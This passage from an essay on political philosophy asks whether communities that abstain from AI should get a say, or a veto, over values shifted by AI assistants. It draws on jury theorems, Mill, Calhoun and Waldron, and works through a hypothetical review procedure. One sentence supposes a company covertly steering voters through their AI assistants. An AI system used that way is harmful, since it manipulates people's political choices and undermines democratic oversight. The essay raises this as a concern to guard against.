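The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a deeper difficulty. We can treat judges as independent if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, but some of those shared influences will be misleading. If a lying witness seems honest, most jurors will get the verdict wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Similarly, if a community's only source on some question is mistaken, surveying more of its members won't help.

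Judges also have to do better than chance. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time, and larger groups do worse. Members of a close-knit farming community may judge well how to care for a grandmother but poorly how to treat foreigners they have never met. AI users may have their own weaknesses. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with access to AI advice, at least some of it wrong, were less willing to suspend judgement. Their share of correct answers was also lower, by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 11 when something was.

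The theorem's most basic requirement is that the question has a right answer, and questions about values may not have one. Hutchinson (2008) doubts that there are reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. If he is right, the 68 percent has no meaning for such decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a right answer need not be a fact independent of society. It could depend on moral standards that the society constructed before the vote. But if moral standards are whatever a society has come to accept, AI may have changed them, and abstainers would be applying the old ones. It is safer to apply the theorem to the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as whether old people are less lonely when they live with their children.

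### Mill, Calhoun and Waldron

Someone might be given power for reasons other than being right more often. *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?* (Waldron, 2014) separates arguments for majority decision based on accuracy from those based on efficiency and fairness. The jury theorem concerns only accuracy.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living" so that people could learn in practice what each way of life was worth. By his argument, the rest of society should leave an abstaining community alone and learn from its results. But the argument covers only conduct that doesn't primarily concern others, and a delay or veto by the community would bind everyone. Mill also wanted people to follow their own character instead of other people's customs, so he would not have admired an experiment in which a woman stays in a strict community because she would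 otherwise lose her family.

The best-known defence of a minority veto comes from John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, whose writings are in *Union and Liberty*. Calhoun distinguished a numerical majority, counted across the whole country, from a concurrent majority, in which each major interest must consent through its own majority and so has a veto. He argued that without this veto the largest group would use the government to enrich itself at the others' expense, and that elections alone couldn't prevent this because a majority of voters is as prone to abuse power as a king.

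Slaveholding was the interest Calhoun most wanted to protect. He defended slavery as "a positive good" in an 1837 Senate speech, *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*. In his *Speech against Clay's Compromise Measures* (1850), he asked for a constitutional amendment to restore the South's power to protect itself, and for the North to return people who had escaped slavery. His *Disquisition on Government*, which sets out the theory, calls liberty "a reward to be earned" and denies that all men are born free and equal. About 58 percent of South Carolina's people were enslaved in 1850, and they had no say in the "interest" that was supposed to represent their state.

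A minority veto can serve better purposes than Calhoun's. But whoever speaks for the minority holds the veto, and in a strict religious community that would often be its bishops or rabbis.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that courts shouldn't be able to strike down laws, and much of his argument applies to any small body with a veto. People who disagree about rights still need a way to settle the matter, and majority voting gives each person the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. Waldron finds no adequate answer to a citizen who loses in court and asks why nine judges should decide instead, especially since the judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote. A veto held by a thousand abstainers would be even harder to justify, because elected politicians at least choose the judges.

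Waldron accepts that majorities can be tyrannical, but doesn't think losing a vote makes someone a victim of tyranny. The danger is that the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights it violates. Abstainers who dislike how AI users treat their own parents may be outvoted, but their own rights aren't violated. If a legislature imposed AI tutors on Amish schools, the Amish would be both outvoted and directly affected. Waldron allows that isolated minorities who face prejudice may need an unelected body to protect them. This could justify protecting abstainers' way of life, but not giving them power over how other people live.

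Waldron's argument also depends on elections and legislatures working reasonably well. If a company covertly steered most voters through their AI assistants, that condition wouldn't be met. But Waldron warns that the failure of one institution doesn't by itself justify handing power to another, which may be no better. Stopping the company would be a more direct remedy than giving abstainers a veto.

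### Communities whose views most people reject

Only men can become Amish ministers or bishops. Strict Haredi communities separate men and women at worship and school, and discourage contact with outsiders. One could reasonably ask why anyone should consult such groups about the values of a whole society.

One reply is that researchers can compare AI users with an abstaining community without approving of its opinions, because they use only the difference in how much the two groups change. Suppose support for women in leadership rises from 80 to 86 on an index among AI users, and from 20 to 22 in the abstaining community. The estimated effect of AI is 4 points, and it would be the same if the community had gone from 70 to 72.

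However, the two groups' opinions about women probably wouldn't have changed equally without AI. A new law on parental leave might move opinion by 4 points in a secular town and not at all in a community with fixed roles for men and women. The law would then account for the whole estimated effect of AI. On these questions, researchers should rely more on secular abstainers or a holdout population.

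The reply also works only for the weaker powers. Published results, a review trigger and an automatic delay can all depend on the difference in change alone. But a veto depends on what the group wants, and a say in training depends on which answers its members prefer, so their opinions about women would count directly. Anyone who defends a reference population by saying its opinions don't matter can't also argue for giving it a veto or a say in training.

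Even with a trigger, the reference population may not be moving in the right direction. After cable television reached the Indian villages, women there thought wife-beating was acceptable in fewer situations. A trigger would have flagged that change too, and sensible reviewers would have welcomed it.

It also matters whose answers count within the group. Waldron would object to a procedure that excluded women, even if it were used to decide how democracy itself should work. A private survey gives a mother's answer the same weight as a bishop's, but a veto held by the community's leaders would not.

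Mill considered a similar case, Mormon polygamy. He thought it was unjust to women, but he opposed suppressing it by force as long as unhappy members were free to leave and the Mormons didn't attack other people. One can tolerate and study a community on these terms without giving it power over anyone else.

### A 6-point difference from start to finish

Suppose a country has a reference population of nine unconnected communities. Before the first survey, its parliament decides that a review will begin if the likely range for AI's effect on any value lies entirely above 2 points. On the ageing-parents index, the estimated effect is 6 points, with a likely range of 4 to 8, so the review begins.

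The survey team first has a second team repeat the analysis from the raw data. It then tells the communities what it found, and a week later publishes all the results, including those for values that showed no gap. AI companies find out when the public does, so they have no head start on a publicity campaign.

An independent board then has six months to check the finding, starting with causes other than AI. It compares AI users in cities where rents rose steeply with AI users elsewhere, and estimates that rents explain 2 of the 6 points, leaving 4. Contact diaries suggest that the reference population absorbed about 20 percent of AI's effect from neighbours and newspapers, so the board divides 4 by 0.8 to get a corrected estimate of 5 points.

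Next, the board investigates how AI could have had this effect. Its staff ask the main assistants several hundred questions about elderly relatives, and find that most answers stress family duty while few mention the burden on the carer. In a randomised trial, users' scores rise less if their assistant mentions both the duty and the burden. If the trial had found no difference, the board would have to report that it couldn't explain the gap.

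These checks can't settle whether the change is good. Some old people may be less lonely, while their daughters may have to give up jobs to look after them. A randomly chosen panel hears from both groups. Members of the reference population can give evidence, but they have no extra vote. Suppose the panel concludes that the rise is acceptable, but that assistants should mention the burden on carers.

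Parliament decides whether to require this. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons within three months. Companies may change their assistants sooner, and each family still decides where its grandmother lives. Nobody tries to push AI users' average back to where it would have been without AI.

The board can't order anything permanent. If the government plans to replace its last human advisers on elder care with a chatbot, the board can postpone the change once, for up to six months, because rebuilding such a service would be slow.

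Two years later, researchers repeat the survey. If the assistants now mention the costs to carers and AI's estimated effect has fallen from 5 points to 2, the board's explanation was probably right. If the effect is still 5 points, people may have kept the values they had already picked up, or the board may have found the wrong cause. In the meantime, developers mustn't train their assistants on the reference population's answers, because a smaller gap would then not be evidence that the board was right.
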